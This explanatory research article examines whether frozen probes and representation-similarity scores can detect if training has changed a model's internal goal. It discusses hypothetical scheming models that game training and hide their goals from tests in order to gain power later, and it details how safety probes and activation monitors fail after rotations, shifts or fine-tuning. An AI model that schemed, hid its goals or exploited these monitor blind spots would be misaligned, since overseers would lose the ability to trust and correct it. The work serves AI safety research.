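# Frozen probes and representation similarity as tests of whether a model's internal goal has moved during training

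## Why behaviour cannot show whether an internal goal has changed

Frozen probes and representation similarity scores compare the internals of a neural network at different points in its training. Researchers mostly use them to track how a network encodes some property of its input, such as whether a sentence is true or a request is harmful. A harder use, relevant to AI safety, could be to test whether training has changed a model's goal. The model's behaviour often can't show this, partly because of how training works and partly because the model might have something to gain by behaving well.

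A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training runs the model, scores its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for doing a task well, and an episode is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to earn that reward. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

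### The goal-guarding hypothesis

In *Scheming AIs*, a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2023) examined whether advanced models might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. Carlsmith defines a training-gamer as a model that understands the process training it and aims at reward on the episode, and a schemer as a training-gamer that does this to get power for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith's gut estimate was a chance of about 25% that a capable, goal-directed model trained by ordinary methods would be performing well in substantial part to gain power later.

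The usual argument for why a model would benefit from scheming is that scheming preserves its goals. Suppose a model has acquired a goal that extends beyond the episode, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If it pursues paperclips openly, it loses reward, and SGD alters it. If it does what the trainers reward, the pressure to alter it should ease, and the paperclip goal may survive training more or less intact. Carlsmith calls the claim that this works the goal-guarding hypothesis. The hypothesis is about what SGD does, whatever the model intends, so a model could try to guard its goal and fail.

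The crystallization hypothesis, an extreme form of the goal-guarding hypothesis, is that a model's goals basically stop changing once it starts training-gaming. In a looser form, the goals still change somewhat, but much less than they otherwise would, and little enough that guarding them is still worthwhile.

The argument for crystallization is based on a picture of a model as an engine with a slot for a goal. Once the model is aiming at reward, for whatever ulterior reason, the slot already points the engine in the best direction for getting reward. Changing the slot could only make performance worse, so SGD can improve only the engine.

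Carlsmith doubts this, mainly because real models may have nothing like a separate slot for goals. Their goals could be tangled up with the heuristics and patterns of attention that also make up their skills, in which case SGD could hardly improve the skills without disturbing the goals. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years, in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce better-than-expected stacking. The altruist stacks as well as possible to keep the machine from changing anything else. It still seems unlikely that the altruist would finish with the same goals and only better technique. The example relies on intuitions about human brains, and how separable goals and skills are in a neural network is an empirical question.

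Another objection, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, works even if the slot is real. On the goal-guarding story, many different goals lead to the same good behaviour. A model that behaves well so that it can make paperclips later gets the same reward as one that behaves well so that it can make staples later. Reward therefore doesn't push SGD toward either goal, and the model's goal seems free to "float around" among all the goals that would motivate scheming. A paperclip-maximizer that expected to become a staple-maximizer would have little reason to behave well, and Carlsmith guesses that it wouldn't.

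In many reinforcement-learning methods, the size of an update depends on how much better or worse than expected an output scored. Once a model reliably earns full reward on every output, no output scores better or worse than expected, so the reward stops changing the model. This gives some support to crystallization. But the reward also stops holding the goal in place, and the weights can keep moving for other reasons. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that representations kept drifting long after behaviour had settled, as noise in the updates accumulated. If the model earns less than full reward, SGD keeps adjusting it to perform better, and those adjustments may well change its goals.

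### Why equal behaviour fits both answers

A model can give the same outputs and earn the same reward at two checkpoints whether or not its goal changed between them. If the goal crystallized, it might be paperclips at both checkpoints. If it floated, it might be paperclips at the first and staples at the second. Both accounts predict the same good behaviour, so the behaviour can't show which is right, and more test questions of the same kind won't help.

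Two different goals should lead to different actions somewhere, most obviously where the model could pursue them without being caught, so testing the model in such situations might tell the goals apart. But a scheming model has reason to hide its goal in anything it recognises as a test. The situation that matters most is one where the model really could escape or seize control. Nobody can safely set that up, and a staged version works only if the model believes it is real. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously and uses Holden Karnofsky's name for it, the King Lear problem. He therefore wants evidence about motives that doesn't come from behaviour.

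Behavioural tests work better when the experimenters planted the goal themselves, because they then know what triggers the behaviour, which nobody knows for a goal that arose on its own. Carlsmith discusses a design by Hubinger and colleagues (2023) in which experimenters train a model to give a malign output on episodes labelled "Deployment", train it further to be helpful and harmless, and then check whether it still gives the malign output. Even if it does, the mechanism producing that output may have changed.

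That last possibility does not depend on scheming, because a network can produce the same behaviour through many different internal computations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this exactly for two-layer linear networks. Multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse changes the numbers passing between the layers but leaves the output the same. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, Braun and colleagues rearranged the internal responses to 1,024 images until together they formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any training image's predicted class.

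There is evidence that ordinary training leaves internal differences that barely show in behaviour. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of small networks. The two networks in each pair had different training histories, then went through 10,000 updates of the same training. Mean accuracy ended at 98.6% for one history and 98.5% for the other, but a score of the remaining internal difference stayed clearly above zero, at 0.153 (95% interval 0.144 to 0.164). The paired networks also disagreed on 2.7% of individual predictions, so equal average scores can hide differences in behaviour as well.

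Those were separate networks, whereas the question about goals concerns one model over time. Within a single model, Wilam (2026) found in *Representational drift in a code model* that the set of neurons carrying a given Python construct was still changing at the last checkpoint, even for constructs on which performance had levelled off within the first 4% of training. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) reserves the term "representational drift" for a change in how a network represents a task with no change in its performance. The broader term "latent drift" covers any change in internal representations between checkpoints, whether or not behaviour changes.

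### Activations, linear probes and AUROC

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. A layer's activations are the vector of numbers it produces for one input at one token position. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each position has a running vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds its result to. A model's goal representation, if it has one, is whatever in its activations encodes what the model is aiming at and is used to choose its actions.

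Nobody can read such vectors by eye. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one labelled property from them. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a score. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) gives a recipe for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Each dataset holds 200 pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, on subjects such as cities or Spanish-English translation. Logistic regression, a standard fitting method, finds the weights that best separate the two groups at each layer. The recipe keeps a layer's probe only if its AUROC on the training statements is at least 0.95.

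AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose a layer produced two numbers per statement instead of thousands, and fitting the probe at an early checkpoint gave the rule "twice the first number minus the second".

| Statement | Label | Early activations | Probe score | Later activations | Same probe's score |
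|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | true | (3, 1) | 5 | (1, 3) | −1 |
| Osaka is in Japan | true | (2, 1) | 3 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Quito is in Ecuador | true | (2, 3) | 1 | (3, 2) | 4 |
| Lyon is in Chile | false | (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Osaka is in Kenya | false | (0, 1) | −1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Quito is in Norway | false | (1, 3) | −1 | (3, 1) | 5 |

At the early checkpoint, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. By the later checkpoint, the two numbers have swapped places for every statement, and the old rule ranks only two of the nine pairs correctly, an AUROC of about 0.22. The swap loses no information, and if the next layer's weights have swapped to match, the model's outputs are unchanged.

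### Two ways to compare checkpoints

The table's last column uses a frozen probe, meaning one fitted at an early checkpoint, where it works, and applied unchanged to the activations of later checkpoints. If the probe still ranks the examples well, the property can still be read in the old way; if it doesn't, the encoding has changed somehow. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the course of reinforcement learning on a coding reward. Anyone who reuses an old probe on a newer model assumes that no such fall has occurred. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which deals with probes for harmful prompts, calls this the "preserved-representation assumption". The method needs labels, and people can label prompts as harmful or harmless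 much more easily than they can label a model's activations by the goal it was ultimately pursuing.

Similarity scores don't require labels. Researchers run the same inputs through both checkpoints, record the activations of the same layer each time, and compute a single number for how alike the two sets are. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether inputs with similar activations at one checkpoint also have similar activations at the other. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the directions in which each set of activations varies most and measures how well they match up linearly. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) reports that networks can retain earlier tasks while the similarity between their representations declines with each further task learned. These scores cover everything the layer encodes about the chosen inputs, and a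 goal would be only one contributor among many.

The two measurements can disagree about the same change. In the example with six statements, swapping the two numbers leaves every distance between statements unchanged, so CKA is exactly 1, but the frozen probe's AUROC falls sharply. Both results are correct, because the direction the old probe relied on has moved while the pattern of similarities has stayed the same.

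### Two claims that need different evidence

A study of a training-gaming model's checkpoints needs quite different evidence to conclude that the goal representation moved than to conclude that it stayed frozen. These conclusions are therefore not two outcomes of one test, with a low score meaning movement and a high score meaning none.

One good instance is enough to show movement, provided that the difference exceeds measurement noise and that what moved is the goal representation. The second condition is harder to establish, because activations shift during training for many reasons, including new skills and formatting habits, and we can't tell from a falling score which of them caused it. Even if the goal representation did move, the goal need not have changed. A paperclip-maximizer would still have the same goal after a swap of coordinates that the next layer undoes, whereas Grace's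 drift from paperclips to staples would be a change of goal.

A claim that the representation stayed frozen has to cover every place where the goal might be encoded, but a probe that keeps working covers only one direction, at one layer and one set of token positions. The choice of position can matter a lot. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The probes transferred with little loss at the text's tokens, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Testing only the text tokens would have suggested that the representation was stable. Finding no change is also weak evidence unless the measurement would have detected a change large enough to matter.

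How large a change in the goal must be to count against the goal-guarding hypothesis depends on which version is being tested. Crystallization predicts essentially no change in the goal's content, so even a small change, if securely established, would count against it. The looser version allows some change. In Carlsmith's example, training turns a paperclip-maximizer into a maximizer of blue paperclips. The original model would lose a little to the cost of blue paint, but would still much rather empower this successor than an agent with an unrelated goal. The change is too large even for the looser version when an altruist comes out of the desert caring only about bricks, because the altruist has lost everything the deal was for.

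## Five different things "the representation moved" can mean

A goal representation can move whether or not the goal changes. A toy model small enough to check by hand helps distinguish the cases. The model takes a description of a plan as input and either carries out the plan or declines. One of its layers produces three numbers for each description.

| No. | Plan | Topic (t) | Paperclips (s) | Staples (u) |
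|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up a factory to make paperclips and staples | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Repaint a factory | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Bend spare wire in an office into paperclips | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | Cut spare wire in an office into staples | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The topic t is 1 for a factory and −1 for an office. The goal feature s is 1 if the plan would make paperclips and −1 if it wouldn't, and u is defined the same way for staples. Across the four plans, t = (1, 1, −1, −1), s = (1, −1, 1, −1) and u = (1, −1, −1, 1), and no two of these patterns are correlated.

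The starting activations are (t, 0.2s, 0), so plan 1 gives (1, 0.2, 0) and plan 2 gives (1, −0.2, 0). The goal feature is deliberately small because a layer encodes much besides a goal, and here the topic contributes 25 times as much variance as the goal. The readout, the later part of the model that turns activations into an action, multiplies the three numbers by the weights (0, 1, 0), adds up the results, and carries out the plan if the total is above zero, so it carries out plans 1 and 3. In the toy, having paperclips as a goal means only that the model selects plans in this way.

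### The five changes

Here, h(x) denotes the activations on input x at an early checkpoint, and h′(x) denotes the activations on the same input at a later one.

- A shift adds the same vector to every input's activations: h′(x) = h(x) + c. In the toy, c is (0, 0.5, 0).
- A change of coordinates multiplies every input's activations by the same invertible matrix: h′(x) = h(x)A. If A preserves all lengths and angles it is orthogonal, and work on neural networks usually calls it a rotation. Other invertible matrices also stretch or skew. The toy swaps the first two numbers.
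- Loss removes a property that some reader could recover from h(x), so that the same kind of reader can't recover it from h′(x). In a replacement, something else takes its place. In the toy, the staples pattern takes the place of the paperclips pattern.
- The arrival of a new feature adds a vector whose size varies with the input: h′(x) = h(x) + f(x)d, where d is a direction that the layer wasn't using and f is unrelated to the goal feature. The toy puts 2u in its empty third place.
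- A change in readout leaves h′(x) = h(x) for every input and alters only the later weights. The toy flips the sign of the weight on the second number.

To settle the true answer in each case, we have to say what the later weights do as well.

| Change | Activations afterwards | Readout afterwards | Plans carried out | Has the goal changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (t, 0.2s, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 and 3 | No |
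| Shift | (t, 0.2s + 0.5, 0) | (0, 1, 0), threshold raised to 0.5 | 1 and 3 | No |
| Rotation | (0.2s, t, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 and 3 | No |
| Replacement | (t, 0.2u, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 and 4 | Yes, to making staples |
| New feature | (t, 0.2s, 2u) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 and 3 | No |
| Readout change | (t, 0.2s, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 2 and 4 | Yes, to avoiding paperclips |

The activations alone don't determine the last column. If the readout had stayed at (0, 1, 0) after the swap, it would have been reading the topic, and the model would have carried out both factory plans and neither office plan. Its goal would then have changed, with exactly the activations the table lists under "rotation". The readout change has the same activations as no change, so any method that looks only at activations must give the same result in both cases.

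The result in the replacement row depends on the kind of reader. No weighted sum of the new activations, with any threshold, separates plans 1 and 3 from plans 2 and 4, so a linear reader can't recover the paperclips pattern. But s equals t·u. The factory plan that makes staples also makes paperclips, while the office plan that makes staples doesn't. A reader that can multiply the first two numbers recovers 0.2s exactly.

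### Why coordinates are partly arbitrary

The swap in the toy example doesn't change the output because the next layer's weights are swapped too. The same is true of any rotation Q of the activations h, as long as the next weights W are multiplied by its inverse, which is the transpose Qᵀ. The product is then unchanged, since (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW. Transformers have more parts than the two-layer linear networks of Braun and colleagues, so it's less obvious how freely their activations can be rotated without changing the output.

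Most of this freedom to change the representation without changing the output remains in the residual stream. Because every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through linear maps, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, expected its individual coordinates to have no special meaning. Rotating the stream takes more steps than rotating one layer of a simple network, because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers have written. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that the model's output stays the same if you rotate the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, rotate everything that any layer writes, and undo the rotation wherever the stream is read, including at the final step that predicts the next token.

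The proof must account for normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters a layer. One version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. A stretch changes different vectors' lengths by different factors, and the next weights can't generally correct for that. The appendix to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) therefore allows any invertible matrix in a transformer without normalisation, but only orthogonal matrices in one with RMSNorm. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes the vector's component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. A rotation must then either preserve that direction or reverse it. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by moving the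 subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm one.

RMSNorm layers usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. A model with these gains can still encode the same function in rotated coordinates, but this takes a more elaborate adjustment than a reordering. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, showed that if the gains differ and stay separate from the neighbouring weights, the only rotations that carry through are signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip signs. The toy's swap is one of these. But the appendix to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* gives a construction that keeps the gains where they are and permits any rotation. The next weights cancel the gains, undo the rotation, and apply the gains again.

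In practice, both kinds of change can have little measured effect on a model. Sweeney applied random signed permutations to five RMSNorm models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and no logit (the raw score for a possible next token) changed by more than about 0.0001. By contrast, flipping signs at random in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed logits by 105.8. Elhage and colleagues applied a random full rotation to a 200-million-parameter model with a single shared gain, and its loss changed by less than the difference between two random seeds.

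How much the representation inside a layer can be transformed without changing the model's output depends on where in the layer it is. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists arbitrary invertible maps within each attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Many current models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the head's queries and keys. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that the queries and keys in these models can rotate only separately within each pair, while the values, which carry the information being moved, can still rotate freely. The hidden units of the feed-forward part have much less freedom because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. They can swap places, but later weights can't in general undo a mixture of them. A researcher who records hidden units therefore has less reason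 to worry about rotation than one who records the residual stream.

### What training does with the freedom

A network may be able to rotate its representation without consequence, but training won't necessarily rotate it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) works out a case in which it does. The network is linear and learns to reproduce its input. Because large weights are penalized, only rotations of the hidden layer leave the loss unchanged, rather than all invertible maps. The equally good settings of the weights form a surface. If noise in SGD pushes the weights off the surface, the loss rises and the gradient brings them back. Nothing corrects pushes along the surface, so they add up to a random walk that slowly rotates the whole hidden representation while task performance holds steady. This resembles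 Grace's picture of a goal floating among equivalent alternatives, except that here only the encoding changes.

The argument assumes that learning has essentially finished. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) uses the same split between fluctuation and random walk, and it assumes optimal performance and a fixed data distribution. Reinforcement learning on a language model often meets neither condition, because the model is still improving and trains on its own changing outputs.

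Large models also rarely train with plain SGD. According to *MUON+* (2026), Adam and its variant AdamW remain the dominant optimisers, although production systems such as Kimi and GLM use the newer Muon. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient, so the update depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, but a general rotation does.

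*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested this on pairs of small transformers learning addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair started out computing the same function, but one had its query and key weights rotated inside each attention head. Both then trained on the same data in the same order. With SGD they kept computing the same function, but with Adam their outputs separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the product of their query and key weights, which rotation doesn't affect, differed by 56%. So a rotation that doesn't change a model's goal could still affect which goal further training with Adam produces, though nobody has shown this.

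Adam's dependence on coordinates also affects the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If coordinates were arbitrary, large features should have been spread over all of them. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding error as causes and suspected Adam. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD. They measured excess kurtosis, which is near zero when no coordinates stand out. It passed 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD.

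At larger scale, Adam isn't the only cause of high excess kurtosis. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. Excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam, 1,575.12 when they used Muon for everything except the embeddings, and still 361.35 with no Adam at all. It fell to 0.04 only when they combined Muon with a single shared gain per normalisation layer and an extra learned map next to the embeddings.

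So a model trained in the usual way has favoured axes, and a wholesale swap like the toy's is unlikely between two of its checkpoints. Sweeney compared models with later versions trained from them and found that between 96.2% and 100% of residual-stream coordinates still matched themselves better than any other coordinate. Smaller rotations are still possible, because each coordinate can remain its own best match while the direction that encodes some property tilts. The result also doesn't carry over to models pretrained separately. For one such pair, no reordering of coordinates with sign flips predicted one model's activations from the other's better than a constant guess, and even an unrestricted linear map explained less than half of the variance.

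### Which changes would count as a changed goal

A change of coordinates that later weights undo leaves every decision the same, so it isn't a change of goal. For each of the other four changes, there are cases where it's unclear whether the goal has changed.

A shift is harmless in the toy example because the threshold moves with it. It would also be harmless if the model compared several plans and carried out the one with the highest score, since every score rises equally. If the threshold stayed at zero, the model would carry out all four plans, so it wouldn't be pursuing paperclips in any useful sense. We could still say that its preference was intact and it had only become readier to act, because it would score paperclip plans higher, at 0.7 against 0.3.

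Something like this happens in real models. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options by training a small addition to one layer's weights. The addition moved activations along nearly the same line whatever the text, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Training a single constant vector instead worked at least as well at making the model describe itself as risk-seeking. A preference for risk isn't quite a goal, but it changes which outcomes a model chooses, so some shifts probably should count as goal changes.

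A constant vector can affect a model differently depending on the prompt. Wang and colleagues also trained one to make the model take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. It worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, apparently because later attention layers combined the shifted activations with the trigger. A shift could therefore change what a model pursues in one situation but not in others.

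A shift can also reflect little more than the subject of the training data, which makes it poor evidence of a new goal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. Their average activations had shifted even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and adding more of the shift made the models write in the style of the fine-tuning data. The suspected cause is overfitting, and mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the effect.

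Replacement is the clearest case of a changed goal, provided that the readout follows whatever replaced the old feature. It wouldn't count if later layers had learned to multiply topic by staples, because the model would still be choosing paperclips, or if the paperclips feature had merely moved to a layer or token position that nobody recorded. Replacement can also be partial. Carlsmith's maximizer of blue paperclips keeps most of the old goal, so a yes-or-no answer describes it poorly.

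A new feature doesn't change the goal if nothing downstream uses it. A model can learn to recognise opportunities to make staples without aiming to make any. If the readout gave the third number a weight, staples would start to influence the model's choices, and its goal would have changed. A new feature can also affect behaviour less directly, through normalisation. Adding 2u raises the squared length of every activation vector in the toy from 1.04 to 5.04, so after RMSNorm the goal feature would be only about 45% of its former size. The toy's decisions would stay the same because they depend only on the sign, but a model that acted only above some fixed positive score might stop acting.

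In the toy, the readout change counts as a change of goal because a single step separates the goal feature from the action. A real model could do a lot of planning between the two. Suppose a paperclip-maximizer starts training-gaming and declines paperclip plans because declining earns reward. Near the output, paperclips would now count against a plan, much as they do after the toy's sign flip, but the model would be declining in order to get paperclips later. A change in readout is a change of goal only if it affects what the model values for its own sake, not just how the model pursues it.

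Training can also leave an old tendency in the weights but stop the model from acting on it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had made its text less toxic. The vectors that promote toxic words were still there, but the residual stream had shifted so that it mostly no longer triggered them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found this account too simple. In several models, small changes were spread over all the feed-forward neurons, and nearly half of them pushed towards toxicity. As in the first paper, though, the vectors that those neurons write had barely changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after training. If training did this to a goal, the goal would no longer guide the model's actions on the training inputs, so by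 the definition used here it would have dropped out of the goal representation on those inputs. Someone worried about scheming would still want to know whether other inputs could bring it back.

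## What a frozen probe detects and what it misses

A linear probe scores an input as w·h + b, where h is the input's activations, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. A frozen probe keeps w and b fixed, so if training moves an input's activations from h to h′, the score changes by w·(h′ − h). This change depends only on how far the activations moved along w, so the probe misses any movement at right angles to w.

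In a wide layer, most directions are nearly at right angles to the probe's direction, w. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, calculated that the cosine between w and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions averages about 0.012 in absolute value. If training pushed all activations in a random direction, the probe would pick up about 1% of the push. But a real push might be very long, or might align with w more than a random one would.

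AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's scores. The operating point also depends on where the scores lie relative to a fixed threshold, so a change in the activations can alter the operating point without changing AUROC.

### How shifts and rotations change the scores

Shifting every activation by a vector c changes every probe score by w·c. The scores keep their order, so AUROC stays the same. The operating point changes unless c is perpendicular to w.

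Suppose the scores of negative examples follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of positive examples follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and detects 75% of the positives. If every score rises by 1, the threshold is only 1.33 above the negatives' mean, and the false-positive rate increases to about 9.2%. If every score falls by 1, the false-positive rate drops to about 0.04% and the probe detects only 37% of the positives. AUROC is 0.983 in all three cases. With a less strict threshold that starts at 5% false positives, the same upward shift raises the rate to 26%, which is about five times the starting rate instead of nine.

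For a rotation, suppose the average positive and the average negative example differ by a vector δ, and individual examples have Gaussian scatter around their class average, equal in all directions. The best linear probe points along δ. Let d be the length of δ divided by the standard deviation of the scatter. If scores are measured in units of that standard deviation, the difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's has mean d and variance 2. AUROC is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian below x.

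If δ has rotated by an angle θ in a later checkpoint, the frozen probe detects only its component along w. The separation between the classes is multiplied by cos θ while the scatter along w stays the same, so AUROC becomes Φ(d cos θ/√2). The table gives results for d = 3. Its last column assumes the threshold is reset after the rotation to keep false positives at 1%.

| Rotation | Separation along w | AUROC | Positives caught at 1% false positives |
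|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 30° | 2.60 | 0.967 | 61% |
| 45° | 2.12 | 0.933 | 42% |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.856 | 20% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.500 | 1% |

If the goal's direction rotates 30° away from the frozen probe, AUROC falls by less than 0.02, which a researcher could easily attribute to noise. The drop is small because the cosine of the angle hardly falls at small angles and AUROC flattens near its maximum of 1. The share of positives detected at a low false-positive rate is more sensitive to rotation, because it depends on examples near the edge of the negatives' range.

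Without equal scatter, a much smaller rotation can break the probe. In the toy model with the four paperclip and staple plans, the goal feature is much smaller than the topic feature. Suppose the activations (t, 0.2s, 0) rotate by an angle φ within the plane of the first two numbers. The second number, which the probe reads, becomes 0.2s·cos φ + t·sin φ. Once φ passes 11.3°, the topic outweighs the goal feature, and the probe scores repainting a factory above making paperclips in an office. AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. Under equal scatter, a rotation of 11.3° would keep 98% of the separation. If a model's goal is a small feature surrounded by larger ones, a probe for it could fail after a rotation where a probe for a more prominent property would still work.

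A frozen probe can also separate the classes better on real activations than the cosine rule predicts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared four base models with eight successors: four chat models and four distilled models, the latter fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. For the distilled models, the cosine rule predicted that the old probe would keep 82% to 86% of the class separation, but it kept 88% to 98%. Across all eight successors, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the size of the change. So the angle between two directions doesn't reliably show whether a probe still works, and a working probe is weak evidence that the direction hasn't moved.

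### The toy's five changes

In the toy example, a probe fitted at the early checkpoint could have w = (0, 1, 0), b = 0 and a threshold of zero. Its positive examples are plans 1 and 3, which make paperclips. The table shows the probe's scores after each of the five changes, with ties counted as half in AUROC.

| Change | Scores for plans 1 to 4 | AUROC | Plans scoring above zero | Has the goal changed? |
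|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 1 | 1 and 3 | No |
| Shift | 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 | 1 | All four | No |
| Rotation | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.5 | 1 and 2 | No |
| Replacement | 0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 and 4 | Yes |
| New feature | 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 1 | 1 and 3 | No |
| Readout change | 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 1 | 1 and 3 | Yes |

The probe's AUROC falls to chance after both the rotation and the replacement, but only the replacement changes the goal, so the fall doesn't by itself show that the goal has changed. The readout change completely reverses the goal, but the probe misses it because every score stays the same.

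The operating point changes in one more case, the shift, where the probe now flags all four plans. In the toy example, this is a false alarm because the model's own threshold moved too. But some shifts do change what a model chooses, as in the fine-tuned Gemma model that took risks, and AUROC can't detect such a shift, however large.

The new feature has no effect on the scores because its direction is at right angles to w. If the two directions had overlapped, the staples pattern would have added noise to the scores and might have lowered AUROC, even though the paperclips feature was still present and in use. The probe would also have given a perfect reading if the model had begun to act on the staples feature, because w gives the third number no weight, whether or not the readout uses it.

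### How often fine-tuning breaks a probe

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, June 2026) tests how often routine updates spoil frozen probes for safety-related properties. The benchmark covers two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 12 kinds of update. Five are forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision so that it takes fewer resources to run. The other seven involve LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by training small extra matrices alongside the original weights.

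Duan trained logistic regression probes on residual-stream activations at the last token of the prompt. The probes tested for four properties: whether a request is harmful, whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a text contains personal information, and a property that Duan calls refusal-compliance. For each property, Duan trained probes at six layers, with five random subsamples of the training data at each layer. A cell is one combination of model, property, update, layer and subsample. Duan planned 2,880 cells, but some quantized versions of Gemma weren't available, which left 2,520. In all the remaining cells, the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update.

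Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05. Quantization caused a big drop in about 2% of cells, while fine-tuning caused one in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. The worst method was QLoRA, which fine-tunes an already quantized model. AUROC ended below 0.70 in 13.75% of the fine-tuning cells and in none of the 840 quantization cells. Quantization is meant to preserve what a model computes, so its small effect on the activations is unsurprising. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

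The four properties differed as much as the updates did. These figures combine all 12 updates.

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in positives caught at 1% false positives | Cells with a big drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21.0% |
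| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 7.9% |

For harmfulness and high stakes, the share of positives caught fell several times as much as AUROC, as the calculation for rotations suggests. Duan offers two reasons for the fragility of the personal-information probes. They may rely on directions in which activations vary little, so that fine-tuning easily displaces them, much like the goal feature in the toy example. Also, two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to handle personal information differently, which may have changed what the probes read. The benchmark doesn't separate these explanations. Retrained probes recovered most of the lost AUROC, so a big drop usually doesn't mean the model had stopped encoding the property.

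The stability of the refusal-compliance probes (7.9%) doesn't show that whatever makes the model refuse stayed in place. The probes were trained on unsafe prompts and on safe prompts that resemble them, such as a question about killing a Python process. The labels describe the prompts, and a model could start or stop refusing such prompts while still telling them apart.

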